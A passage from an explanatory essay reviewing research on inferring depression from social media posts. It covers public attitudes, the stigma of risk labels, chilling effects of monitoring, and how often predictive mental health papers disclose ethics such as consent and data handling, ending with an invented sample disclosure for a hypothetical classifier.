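| Do you support the idea of this software? | 60% | 58% | 66% |
| Would you consent to its use on your own posts? | 44% | 41% | 53% |
| Would you be comfortable with its use on your posts without your explicit consent? | 15% | 16% | 15% |

The differences between people with and without experience of depression were not statistically significant. Respondents also had to assume that the technique worked well, so the 60% supported a much more accurate tool than the one Kelley and colleagues built from tweets.

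On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), respondents tended to agree that the analysis would be intrusive (3.80) and that it might "out" people as depressed (3.73). They were close to neutral on whether it would increase stigma (3.10). They tended to agree that it could find people who struggle to ask for help (3.58), but not that the benefit to society outweighed the risk to their own privacy (2.73).

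Ford and colleagues advertised the survey through mental health charities, and 62% of respondents had experienced depression. The sample therefore doesn't represent the British public well, though it better represents the people whom mental health advertising would target. The survey was also open when news broke in March 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook data, which may have made respondents more suspicious than usual.

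People seem more willing to learn about their risk when they choose the test. *Ethical and social issues in prediction of risk of severe mental illness* (Neiders, Mežinska and van Haren, 2025), a review in *BMC Psychiatry*, cites a survey in which 83% of psychiatric patients said they would take a genetic test for mental illness, and 38% would want it even if no treatment existed. The comparison with Ford and colleagues' 44% is rough, because the surveys asked different people about different tests. But people decide when to take a genetic test, while software that scans posts can produce a result about someone who never asked for one.

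### A human reader or a human helper?

Ford and colleagues' respondents were less comfortable with a person analysing their posts (2.25) than with a computer doing it (2.68). By contrast, Roemmich and Andalibi (2021) found that people wanted more human involvement. For *Data Subjects' Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition-Enabled Wellbeing Interventions*, they interviewed 13 American adults about software that would infer users' emotions from social media and offer support. Most participants disliked the idea, largely because they doubted that a machine could care about them or have a human helper's expertise and moral sense. A minority were reluctantly more positive when they thought about other people, for example if the software could prevent serious harm.

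The two findings are compatible, because people can dislike a stranger reading their posts and still want a person to talk to. Under the alert systems at Facebook and OpenAI, an employee reads what the software flagged but doesn't talk to the person who wrote it.

### What young people expect from a risk score

*‘It is just a prediction; it’s, like, not fact’* (Higson-Sweeney, Peycheva and Breedvelt, 2026) reports interviews from late 2024 with 25 people in the UK aged 16 to 25 about tools that would estimate a person's risk of depression or anxiety from medical records, questionnaires or phone data. Fourteen had experienced a mental health condition, but the study excluded anyone in acute distress. The interviews were short, averaging 22 minutes, and few participants had any experience of such tools.

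Most participants could see a use for a high score. It might make people notice changes in themselves, confirm for someone already struggling that the problem was real, or get them help without a long wait. Participants also worried that people with high scores would watch themselves too closely and mistake ordinary moods for symptoms. One thought a 90% chance of depression would sound almost certain to the person told about it. Another imagined employers turning down applicants who might take too much sick leave.

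Participants thought phone data would reveal more about them than medical records, but they were less willing to share it. So developers can't assume that people will share more intrusive data in return for a more accurate score. Many participants also wanted a health professional to confirm the score and explain it. One of them, Kabir, said he would not trust a model to diagnose him fully.

People who had already sought help raised similar worries. In *Attitudes towards Risk Prediction in a Help Seeking Population*, interviewees from centres for the early detection of mental disorders said a central reason to refuse a prediction was the emotional burden they expected from knowing their risk, rather than from the illness itself.

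### How a label could lead to stigma

*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* uses a definition by the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan, who hold that stigma exists when labelling, stereotyping, separation, loss of status and discrimination occur together. A label alone is therefore not enough. For a software prediction to produce stigma, four things would have to happen:

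1. Somebody attaches the label. For example, the depot's software marks Joan as "probably depressed".
2. Other people learn of it. Joan's supervisor sees the mark.
3. They treat her differently. The supervisor takes her off the list for promotion.
4. She accepts the judgment or hides. Joan starts to think of herself as unreliable, or she stops posting and tells nobody how she feels.

Neiders and colleagues reviewed 129 publications on predicting severe mental illness. Stigma was the most frequently discussed ethical issue, but only 35 publications reported empirical research. They concluded that there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether the worry about stigma is justified. Most research on stigma covers attitudes to people who have a disorder, and people who are only at risk may get a different reaction.

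Evidence for the first two steps comes from systems already in use. Four school monitoring companies advertise a wellness or risk score for each student, and the Vancouver school district accidentally released flagged writing with students' names on it.

Evidence on the stigma of labels comes mostly from experiments in which people read a description of an invented person with a label attached. *Stigma of ultra-high risk for psychosis* (Mendonça, Fekih-Romdhane and Loch, 2024) reviews 38 studies of people at high risk of psychosis, including several of these experiments. In one, 153 psychology students showed about as much stigma towards someone "at risk of psychosis" as towards someone with schizophrenia. The stigma fell when the students learned that only about 35% of people at risk go on to develop psychosis. An alert or report that stated how often its label is wrong might therefore do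 less harm, though nobody tested this with a software prediction.

But in another experiment, with 96 undergraduates, neither the at-risk label nor the schizophrenia label led to more stigma than describing the person as normal or as having a normal reaction to stress. The reaction also depends on who learns of the label. In a study of 365 people, psychiatric professionals showed less prejudice against people at risk than the general public did. Joan might have less to fear from a doctor who saw her score than from a supervisor who did.

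In these experiments, people say what they think of a stranger described on paper, but they may treat a colleague differently. Reports from people who have actually been labelled are better evidence of discrimination, although those people may not know why somebody treated them badly.

### Being told of a risk of psychosis

Doctors label young people as being at high risk of psychosis if they have mild or brief symptoms, such as hearing faint voices, or a family history combined with a decline in functioning. The label resembles a software prediction because most people who receive it never develop the illness.

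Woodberry, Powers and colleagues (2021), in *Emotional and stigma-related experiences relative to being told one is at risk*, interviewed 54 young people (average age 18) at two American clinics before and after a clinician explained their risk. Their negative feelings about being at risk fell after the explanation, whether or not they had heard about their risk before. Their positive feelings did not change.

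Their answers to open questions were more mixed. Asked how it had felt to get the information, 30 of the 54 gave only positive answers. Asked how it would affect the way they saw themselves or the way others saw them, 31 gave only negative answers. Someone can therefore be relieved to have an explanation and still feel diminished by it. About two-thirds thought it better not to tell people about their risk, both before the explanation (69%) and after it (67%).

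The study had no comparison group of at-risk people who hadn't been told of their risk, so it can't show that the explanation caused the improvement. The second interview came 19 days after the first on average, and negative feelings fell further when the gap was longer, so some of the distress may have faded with time.

Yang, Grivel and colleagues (2025), in *Parsing stigma's relationship with the psychosocial functioning of youth*, separated the stigma of the label from the stigma of the symptoms. They asked 113 people who knew they were at risk the same questions twice, once about being told of that risk and once about their symptoms.

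| What the questions measured | Possible scores | Average for symptoms | Average for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame | 3–12 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Secrecy | 0–5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Unfair treatment by others | 5–25 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

Participants felt more ashamed of their symptoms than of the label, but they kept the label more secret. The difference in unfair treatment between the two was not statistically significant. The average score of 9.7 for the label corresponds to roughly the second-lowest of five answers, so participants reported that unfair treatment happened, but not often.

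Yang and colleagues also looked for links between stigma and self-esteem, quality of life and the loss of relationships. Of the nine links they found, eight were with the stigma of symptoms. In the ninth, people who reported unfair treatment because of the label had lower self-esteem. People who kept their symptoms secret were more satisfied with their health, perhaps because secrecy protected some of them from bullying.

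These results may mean that a label adds little to the stigma that symptoms already cause for someone who is ill. But a healthy person whom software flags by mistake has no symptoms, so any stigma would come from the label. The participants had also sought help at specialist clinics, where clinicians explained the risk face to face. If Joan learned of her depression score through her employer, she would have none of that support. The study assessed participants only once, typically less than a month after they learned of their risk, so it can't show how the label affects people over several years.

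### Accepting the judgment

Not everyone accepts a label. In Woodberry and colleagues' study, five of the 30 people who had heard about their risk before the study began did not think they were at risk. Eight of the 24 who had not heard about it already thought they were at risk.

People who accept the label may find relief. In a small study that Mendonça and colleagues describe, people at risk said that others had thought them lazy or unmotivated, and they were glad somebody had finally recognised a mental health condition. *I Was Embarrassed to Go and See a Counsellor*, a 2026 review, reports that full diagnoses also brought some people understanding and relief. Others felt inadequate, and one man said the diagnosis "made me feel like I am the problem".

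A label can also change what people remember. Neiders and colleagues describe experiments in which people who learned that they were genetically susceptible to depression tended to report more past symptoms of it. A software flag might have the same effect. If Joan's doctor told her about the flag before giving her the PHQ-9, she might score higher, and her score could then seem to confirm the flag. Giving her the questionnaire first would avoid this problem.

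### Do people write less openly under monitoring?

Critics of Samaritans Radar feared that it would make people censor their tweets, and many students say that monitoring makes them hold back online. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, about six in ten students at schools with monitoring software agreed that they did not share their true thoughts online because of it. About eight in ten said they were more careful about what they searched for. But students can't easily judge what they would have written without monitoring, and being more careful may sometimes just mean not looking up games in class.

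Records of behaviour are stronger evidence than what people say, and the nearest example comes from government surveillance. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied visits to Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects, such as terrorism, around June 2013, when the press revealed mass surveillance by US intelligence. Visits fell immediately, and the longer trend changed too. These findings make the students' claims more believable, but reading about terrorism is different from telling a friend that you feel hopeless, and monitoring by a school may not affect people in the same way as monitoring by an intelligence agency.

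People also write less for reasons unrelated to monitoring, such as low mood. Of the 44 people who told Ford and colleagues how low mood affected their posting, 33 said they posted less than usual and five said they posted more. In Mikal and colleagues' focus groups, one participant said he withdrew when he felt down, and another said she had never posted anything negative. A school or company that saw fewer sad messages after it introduced monitoring could not tell whether people felt better, were being more careful or were writing less because they felt worse.

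If monitoring does silence people, they could lose support from friends as well as privacy. In Ford and colleagues' survey, three-quarters of people said that on Facebook they shared posts about their state of mind only with friends, so scanning those posts with software goes beyond the audience they chose. Most of those who answered a question about support said they appreciated getting it from friends on social media when they felt low.

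### Do labels keep people away from help?

Evidence on attitudes differs from evidence on behaviour. Mendonça and colleagues describe a Zurich study in which young people at risk who perceived more stigma did not have worse attitudes to seeking help. A year later, neither perceived stigma nor stress about it predicted attitudes to medication or therapy.

But in another study in the same review, 19.2% of people at risk broke off contact with their clinic, and about half of those departures were related to stigma. That is roughly one in ten of everyone the clinic saw. People may approve of treatment and still stop going to a clinic whose name associates them with psychosis. Those who leave may be less likely to answer a questionnaire a year later, so surveys of attitudes could miss them.

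The Zurich researchers also found that people who reported more harm from stigma and more stress about it at the start were more likely to have developed schizophrenia a year later. In a small follow-up, stress about stigma had risen among the five people who became suicidal. These findings fit the idea that stigma makes people more ill, but becoming more ill could also make stigma harder to bear. All the participants were already in contact with researchers or services, so the studies can't show how many people avoid asking for help because they fear a label.

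A reassuring label can also discourage people from seeking help. Several of the young people Higson-Sweeney and colleagues interviewed worried about this, and one said that a low-risk score during a bad time would make him more inclined to dismiss his feelings. They wanted anyone with a low score to hear that they could still get help and that staff would take them seriously.

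## What researchers disclose about ethics

Many of the people whose posts trained these models never agreed to take part, although few respondents to Ford and colleagues' survey were comfortable with that. Readers usually have to rely on a research team's paper to learn how the team handled consent, privacy or possible harm. A statement in the paper about how it handled any of these is an ethics disclosure. Researchers in this field have published advice on these matters since at least 2017, and reviewers have since counted how often papers mention them.

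### Advice from inside the field

Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze (2017), in *Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research*, wrote for computer scientists who had never dealt with an ethics board, the committee that reviews research on people. They described themselves as practitioners, not ethicists, and drew on their own work with tweets about mental illness. They gave eight guidelines:

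1. Apply to the ethics board, even for research that may be exempt from a full review because the data are public.
2. Get informed consent when possible.
3. Do not assume that an exemption for public data also covers contacting users or changing what they see.
4. Protect sensitive data, including any labels the researchers add.
5. Remove names from examples in papers and talks.
6. Remove identities from the data if the analysis does not need them.
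7. Share data only with researchers who will respect the same protections.
8. Be careful about linking a person's accounts on different sites.

The fourth guideline matters because a label can be more sensitive than the post it is based on. Joan published her four-in-the-morning post without the word "depressed" attached. Benton and colleagues suggest keeping labels and posts in separate files, linked only by an anonymous number. For the fifth, they recommend rewording sensitive posts, since anyone could find the author by searching for a quoted sentence. A careful researcher would print something like "Awake until morning and ignoring calls again" instead of Joan's words.

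They accept that nobody can ask millions of users for consent. Instead, they propose that a team publicly state what data it collects and how it protects and uses them, and let users opt out. As with Samaritans Radar, the opt-out helps only people who have heard of it.

Two of the paper's anonymous reviewers disagreed about even the first guideline. One wrote that health research using only public posts was not research on human subjects, while the other doubted that it qualified for an exemption if account names were included.

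*A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States* (Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) sorts the field's problems into three areas: the gap between ethics committees and social media research; questions about validity, data and machine learning; and the implications for the people affected. Including validity makes accuracy an ethical matter. On this view, using Ernala and colleagues' follower model, which failed on real patients, would have been an ethical problem as well as a technical one.

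In 2020, Chancellor and De Choudhury proposed 12 details that every paper should report, such as how the researchers checked their labels and what kinds of error the model made. The list does not include consent or who may use the model. Only 32 of the 75 papers they reviewed gave all five details they considered the minimum for reproducing a model: the number of examples, number of features, algorithm, validation method and a measure of performance. The papers very rarely gave the sensitivity, specificity or predictive value, so a clinician could seldom work out how many of a model's flags would be wrong.

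The Data Hazards project, which began in 2021, uses warning labels modelled on those for chemicals. In *The Data Hazards of Mental Health Prediction*, Di Cara and Haworth (2023) describe applying the labels to their own research, which uses tweets from people in a long-running study of families around Bristol. These people agreed to this use of their tweets and have filled in mental health questionnaires for years. Workshop participants from several disciplines applied several of the project's 11 labels to the research.

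| Label | Why it applies | What the researchers proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Somebody could use a published model to predict an individual's mental health | Share the exact models only with verified researchers who have ethical approval |
| Reinforces existing bias | The study reflects Bristol in the early 1990s and includes few people from ethnic minorities | Test the models for bias before using them |
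| Ranks or classifies people | The models could sort people by their mental state | Predict a point on a scale, not whether someone has an illness |
| Danger of misuse | Somebody could infer the mental state of people who never joined the study | Restrict sharing, or build models that need information only the user can supply |

The remedy for classification is weak, because anyone can turn scores on a scale back into categories by choosing a threshold. The last of the four remedies is the strongest, because a model that required Joan's own answers could not score her in secret, however accurate it was.

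### Thirteen items in 129 papers

*A Systematic Review of Ethics Disclosures in Predictive Mental Health Research* (Ajmani, Chancellor and colleagues, 2023) examined what 129 papers that used machine learning to predict mental illness from social media disclosed about ethics. Of these, 75 came from Chancellor and De Choudhury's earlier review, and the other 54 were published from 2019 to 2022. The researchers built a list of 13 items from earlier writing on ethics and revised it as they read. Three of them coded ten papers together and then divided up the rest. The researchers acknowledge that two of them have papers in the collection.

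| Item | Papers that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| **About the people** | |
| Whether the data were public or private | 71% |
| Whether the researchers interacted with the account holders | 53% |
| Ethics board | 39% |
| Consent | 24% |
| Payment | 9% |
| Plans to tell the people studied, or their community, about the results | 8% |
| **About the data** | |
| Rules for including and excluding people | 96% |
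| Changes to personal data shown in the paper | 81% |
| Removal of identities from the data | 33% |
| Rules for sharing the data | 33% |
| Data storage | 9% |
| **About the impact** | |
| Possible harms | 50% |
| A section on ethics | 47% |

The shares add up to an average of about 5.6 items per paper. Another team would need the three most common items to repeat the experiment. Researchers have to state whom they included to explain their results, and they often did so in the methods section without calling it ethics. A team could retrain the model without knowing whether the account holders ever heard about the results.

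Not every paper that mentioned an ethics board had its approval. One was a 2017 study of schizophrenia on Twitter, for which the researchers had not sought approval because the tweets were public and they had no contact with the users. The 24% for consent also includes papers that explained why the researchers had not asked for it, so researchers obtained consent in at most 24% of the papers.

The sections on ethics varied widely. One 2022 paper said only that its data and methods were "publicly available and do not involve any ethical or moral issues". Others discussed who might misuse the work. A 2019 paper on stress warned that insurance companies might want to infer people's stress automatically. A 2020 paper on the pandemic offered its data only to researchers who gave a public health reason and agreed to keep the data secure.

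### Habits that spread

Ajmani and colleagues call a disclosure "sticky" if it became more common, appeared in more than 66% of a year's papers by 2021, and did not drop sharply afterward. The source of the data, the rules for inclusion and the rules for sharing all qualified. Mentions of data sharing rose from 11% of papers in 2013 to 83% in 2022, while mentions of consent fell from 15% to 8%. Plans to inform people never became common.

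The yearly figures are fragile. The 2022 values for sharing, consent and changes to personal data (83%, 8.33% and 33%) match ten, one and four papers out of 12. If there were only 12 papers, adding one that mentioned consent would have nearly doubled that year's rate. The figures for changes to personal data also look odd. The share of papers mentioning such changes fell from 66% in 2013 to 33% in 2022, but it was 81% over all the years, so it must have been much higher in between.

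Several papers argued that asking social media users for consent could be coercive. This reverses the usual reasoning, in which consent protects people from coercion by letting them refuse. Ajmani and colleagues could not find any further justification for the claim, and they worry that later researchers will cite these papers as support for not asking for consent.

The claim may be less widespread than this suggests. Of the six papers they cite, published between 2015 and 2022, five have the same first author, so much of the repetition could be one group reusing its own wording. A better argument against asking for consent is that a message telling someone that software has picked out their posts for a study of suicide could frighten them, particularly if they are in danger. That is a reason to recruit volunteers, or to ask an ethics board to weigh the distress against the person's right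 to refuse, but it doesn't make a request for consent coercive.

In 47 of the 129 papers (36%), the researchers used data they had not collected themselves. Eight of these papers used data from eRisk, an annual evaluation in which teams compete to detect signs of conditions such as depression as early as possible. Many of the researchers cited the original dataset but did not report how they had stored, changed or shared the data themselves.

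Of the teams that used eRisk, only Trotzek and colleagues reported a privacy problem in it. The organisers had chosen comparison users who had posted recently, so the times of the posts partly revealed who was in which group. The team discarded the times and wrote to the organisers. The flaw also affects accuracy, because a model could use the times to appear to detect depression.

The organisers of the 2015 shared task at CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, built some protection into the data by removing usernames, web addresses and most of the other information attached to each tweet. But removing usernames does not prevent the text searches that Benton and colleagues warned about. Di Cara found that ten of the Twitter studies in her review reused the dataset.

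### Will the average paper cover 75% of the items by 2031?

Ajmani and colleagues forecast that the average paper would cover 75% of their items by 2031 if the trend continued. The average paper mentioned 5.33 items in 2013 and 6.83 in 2021 and 2022, or 41% and 52.5% of the 13. They calculated the trend from 2014, using averages over two years to smooth out unusual ones:

rise per year = (average in 2022 − average in 2014) / 8 = 2.76 percentage points

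The average would then reach 74.6% in 2030 and pass 75% in 2031. But a rise of 2.76 points a year implies that the two-year average in 2014 was only about 4 items, well below the 5.33 in 2013, and a low starting point makes the trend look steeper.

| Start of the trend | Average at the start | Rise per year | Average passes 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About 4.0 items | 2.76 points | 2031 |
| 2013 | 5.33 items | 1.28 points | 2040 |

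Moving the start by one year delays the projected date by nine years. Neither date is very reliable, because both are extrapolated from a straight line between two points. The direction of change is more certain than its speed, and the slower estimate strengthens the review's main complaint that change is too slow.

A paper could also reach 75% by covering ten of the 13 items without mentioning consent, an ethics board or telling people the results. Some items may not apply to every study; for example, a researcher who recruited nobody has no payments to report.

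### What a count of mentions leaves out

Ajmani and colleagues measured what researchers reported, which may differ from what they did. A team might keep its data on a secure server and never mention it. Ajmani and colleagues think researchers are more likely to leave out how they handled data than to leave out that they got consent. This seems right, because researchers who had asked hundreds of people for permission would have little reason not to say so.

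Eickman found some support for this in interviews with six researchers in early 2025. They always told him more about how they managed data than they had included in their papers. He checked the papers of five of them. Four reported approval from an ethics board, but only one had an ethics section, and one gave no details of how the researchers had handled the data.

The interviews also suggest why habits spread more through papers and laboratories than through rules. None of the six researchers named an ethics board or institutional policy as their main source of guidance. They had learned from supervisors and colleagues, from an internship at a health records company, or by copying what the creators of well-known datasets had written. One complained that an ethics board had barred her from giving data to ChatGPT in one project, though she later used a language model much more heavily in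 another. Six people from American universities can't represent the whole field, but their accounts fit the pattern of phrases persisting from paper to paper.

Ajmani and colleagues suspect two other causes. Conferences limit the length of papers, so a paragraph on ethics leaves less room for results, and some authors think that an exemption from ethics board review has already settled the ethical questions.

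Other reviewers found much less disclosure. Di Cara checked 100 of the 164 Twitter studies in her review, including all those from 2020 onwards, for discussion of ethics. Of these, 85 did not discuss it, 11 discussed it thoroughly or had ethical approval, and four stated that ethics did not apply. Some papers printed tweets word for word, occasionally beside the mental health label, and some printed usernames. In at least two cases the researchers had built a website where visitors could enter a tweet or a person's timeline and see a prediction.

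Ajmani and colleagues' figures probably differ from Di Cara's 15% because the two reviews covered different papers and counted differently. Ajmani and colleagues started from a hand-picked list of 41 conferences and journals, whose editors and reviewers may demand more, while Di Cara searched six general databases. Ajmani and colleagues also counted a passing reference to public data or possible harm towards one of their 13 items, which Di Cara would not necessarily have counted as a discussion. The true rate for the whole field may be closer to Di Cara's figure.

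None of the 13 items covers whether a paper states who may use the model or that its output is not a diagnosis. Readers could therefore mistake a score for a diagnosis even if a paper mentions all 13. The item on possible harms comes closest, but a sentence about privacy would satisfy it.

### The checklist at language conferences

Researchers who submit papers to the main computational linguistics conferences must complete the Responsible NLP Research Checklist (NLP is natural language processing, or building software to handle human language). It grew out of a 2021 checklist on reproducibility and later ones on data use and social impact. The current version has 23 questions, answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and some cover risks, privacy, consent and approval by an ethics board. Unlike Ajmani and colleagues' list, it has a question on intended use, and authors who create a dataset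 or model are supposed to specify what it is for.

Checklists are usually private, but the EMNLP 2025 conference published those of all the papers it accepted. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 3,214 of these checklists and used software to extract 73,922 answers. They checked 2,911 items by hand against the original documents and found three errors.

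They report that 53% of authors in the main track dismissed the potential risks of their work. When a "no" answer required an explanation, 44.9% of authors wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. On the question about risks, 17.1% of the explanations were blank. Some authors who answered "yes" pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track papers, the answers contradicted each other, for instance because the authors said they had used no datasets or models and then said they had documented them.

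The 53% seems to combine "no" with "not applicable", since Jinnath and Zhao count only 223 "no" answers on risk in the main track, about 12% of its papers. The figures also cover all of language processing, and someone who has found a faster way to split sentences into words may fairly see no risk worth discussing, but the developer of a depression classifier cannot. Ten words is also a crude test, because "All participants gave written consent" is a better answer than many long ones.

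The blank explanations and the contradictions are harder to excuse, and they suggest that many authors treat the form as a chore. Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues (2024), in *ACL Ready*, note that authors often fill it out at the last moment, when the study is over and it is too late to ask for consent. They propose a language model that helps authors draft the answers. In a test, 12 of 13 users found it useful and easy to use, but those ratings measure convenience. If software makes a plausible paragraph on risk easier to write, the paragraph could become weaker evidence that its authors thought about the risk.

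Jinnath and Zhao recommend rejecting blank explanations, switching off follow-up questions that no longer apply, and having reviewers more closely examine papers that do not discuss risk. These changes would be easy to make, but the checklist would still have no question about whether a score could be mistaken for a diagnosis.

### Statements and audits from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers describe their ethics procedures in detail. *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums*, a 2026 study of Reddit posts, has separate headings for ethics review, consent, privacy and payment. An ethics board at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul exempted the study from full review and waived consent. The researchers kept no usernames, stored the data on secure computers and reworded every quoted post so that nobody could find the original by searching for the quote.

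That short statement covers seven or eight of Ajmani and colleagues' 13 items, far more than the average paper did, and closely follows Benton and colleagues' advice on review and rewording. Still, the people in the dataset may never have heard of the study, and few people would want their posts labelled with narcissistic personality disorder without their knowledge.

*Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how language models handle mental health crises, used public datasets from Hugging Face, a website for sharing data and models. Because the researchers contacted nobody and collected no new data, they concluded that the work needed no ethics review and that informed consent was "not applicable". They still treated the posts as sensitive, made no attempt to identify anyone and reported only combined results.

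Each step in such a chain can be reasonable even if nobody ever asks the people who wrote the posts. Suppose a student copies Joan's post into a dataset about sleep and mood without asking her, because the post is public. A second team downloads and labels the dataset and doesn't ask her either, because it hasn't collected any data. A third trains a depression classifier on those labels and cites the second team's paper. All three could write accurate ethics statements, though Joan never had the chance to refuse. One of Eickman's interviewees had chosen public data on ethical grounds, asking "Why manage things which can be harmful?" Using public data avoids the risk of leaking a private dataset, but it relies on the people who made the public dataset having been careful.

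Ganesan and colleagues, who predicted PTSD severity from diaries, set a higher standard in 2026. They say that removing names does not guarantee anonymity, especially for detailed personal stories, and that researchers often need to withhold the raw text and video. They also want researchers to state who produced the data, under what conditions, and which people the model is meant to work for. A clinic could then check whether its patients resemble the people the model is meant for.

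Audits in neighbouring fields suggest that incomplete reporting extends beyond mental health research. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) found that papers from 2018 to 2025 often omitted the pay, demographics and training of the people who labelled their data, as well as quality checks. The researchers do not treat missing information as evidence that annotators were unpaid or untrained, and they ask others not to use their data to blame individual authors. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026) audits papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of a leading data visualisation conference. For each paper, one person recorded whether the research involved human participants and, if so, whether the authors reported ethical approval, an approval number and informed consent.

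According to the alarmingly titled paper, if a journal later asks for proof of approval, researchers who stated it in their paper are in a much better position than those who didn't. That is a selfish reason to disclose, and it may work better than an appeal to conscience. But it encourages researchers to report what protects them, such as an approval number, more than what would protect Joan, such as a limit on who may score her.

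### A disclosure for an invented classifier

A useful disclosure needs to cover both what the researchers did with people's data and what others may do with the model. The example below uses invented figures and is for an invented classifier that family doctors in Leeds are testing.

| Subject | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| What the score means | The score estimates how closely a patient's Facebook posts resemble those of adults who met the criteria for major depression in a clinical interview. It is not a diagnosis, and nobody should record it as one. |
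| Who may use it | Doctors at the four practices in the trial may use it for adult patients who have given written consent. The licence forbids use by employers, insurers, schools and the police. |
| Whose writing trained it | The researchers invited 3,000 adults in Leeds, and 1,200 agreed to share a year of posts and attend an interview. Each received £30. The researchers excluded anyone who had written fewer than 500 words. |
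| Ethics review | The university's ethics board approved the study (number 2026-114) on condition that participants could withdraw their posts at any time. |
| Storage and sharing | Posts and interview results are on separate encrypted servers. The researchers will delete the posts after five years and will share the model only with teams that have ethical approval. The examples in the paper are invented. |
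| Errors | Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them depressed, the model would flag 70 of the 100 and 135 of the other 900. About two in three flags would be wrong, and 30 depressed patients would get no flag. |
| Where it works badly | The AUC was 0.77 for white participants and 0.65 for Black participants. The researchers have not tested it on night workers or on posts in languages other than English. |
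| After a flag | A doctor telephones within a week and gives the patient the PHQ-9 before mentioning the flag. Patients without a flag get the same access to appointments as before. |
| Telling participants | Every participant will receive a summary of the results and the name of someone to contact. |

The figures in the errors row follow from a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 85% and a base rate of 10%. Doctors can use counts of patients more easily than those percentages.

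Most of the rows correspond to items on Ajmani and colleagues' list. The rows on what the score means, who may use it, its errors and what happens after a flag are additions, and they bear most directly on stigma, monitoring and mistaken diagnosis. The whole table would fit on about one page of a paper or in an appendix, so a page limit is a poor reason to leave it out.

Such a disclosure would also reveal choices that a paper can otherwise leave vague. Six in ten of the people invited declined, and those who agreed may have been more open about their feelings than the patients the doctors will score. The gap between Black and white participants, which an overall AUC does not show, is large enough that the practices would have to decide whether to use the model at all before testing it further.

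The disclosure binds only those who sign the licence, and anyone who obtained a copy of the model could ignore it. It would also be useless if the developers had not tested the model on different groups or had made up the follow-up plan to fill in the row. But if Joan's depot bought the software and ran it on her posts, she could point to the developers' written statements that employers must not use it and that it had never been tested on people who work at night.
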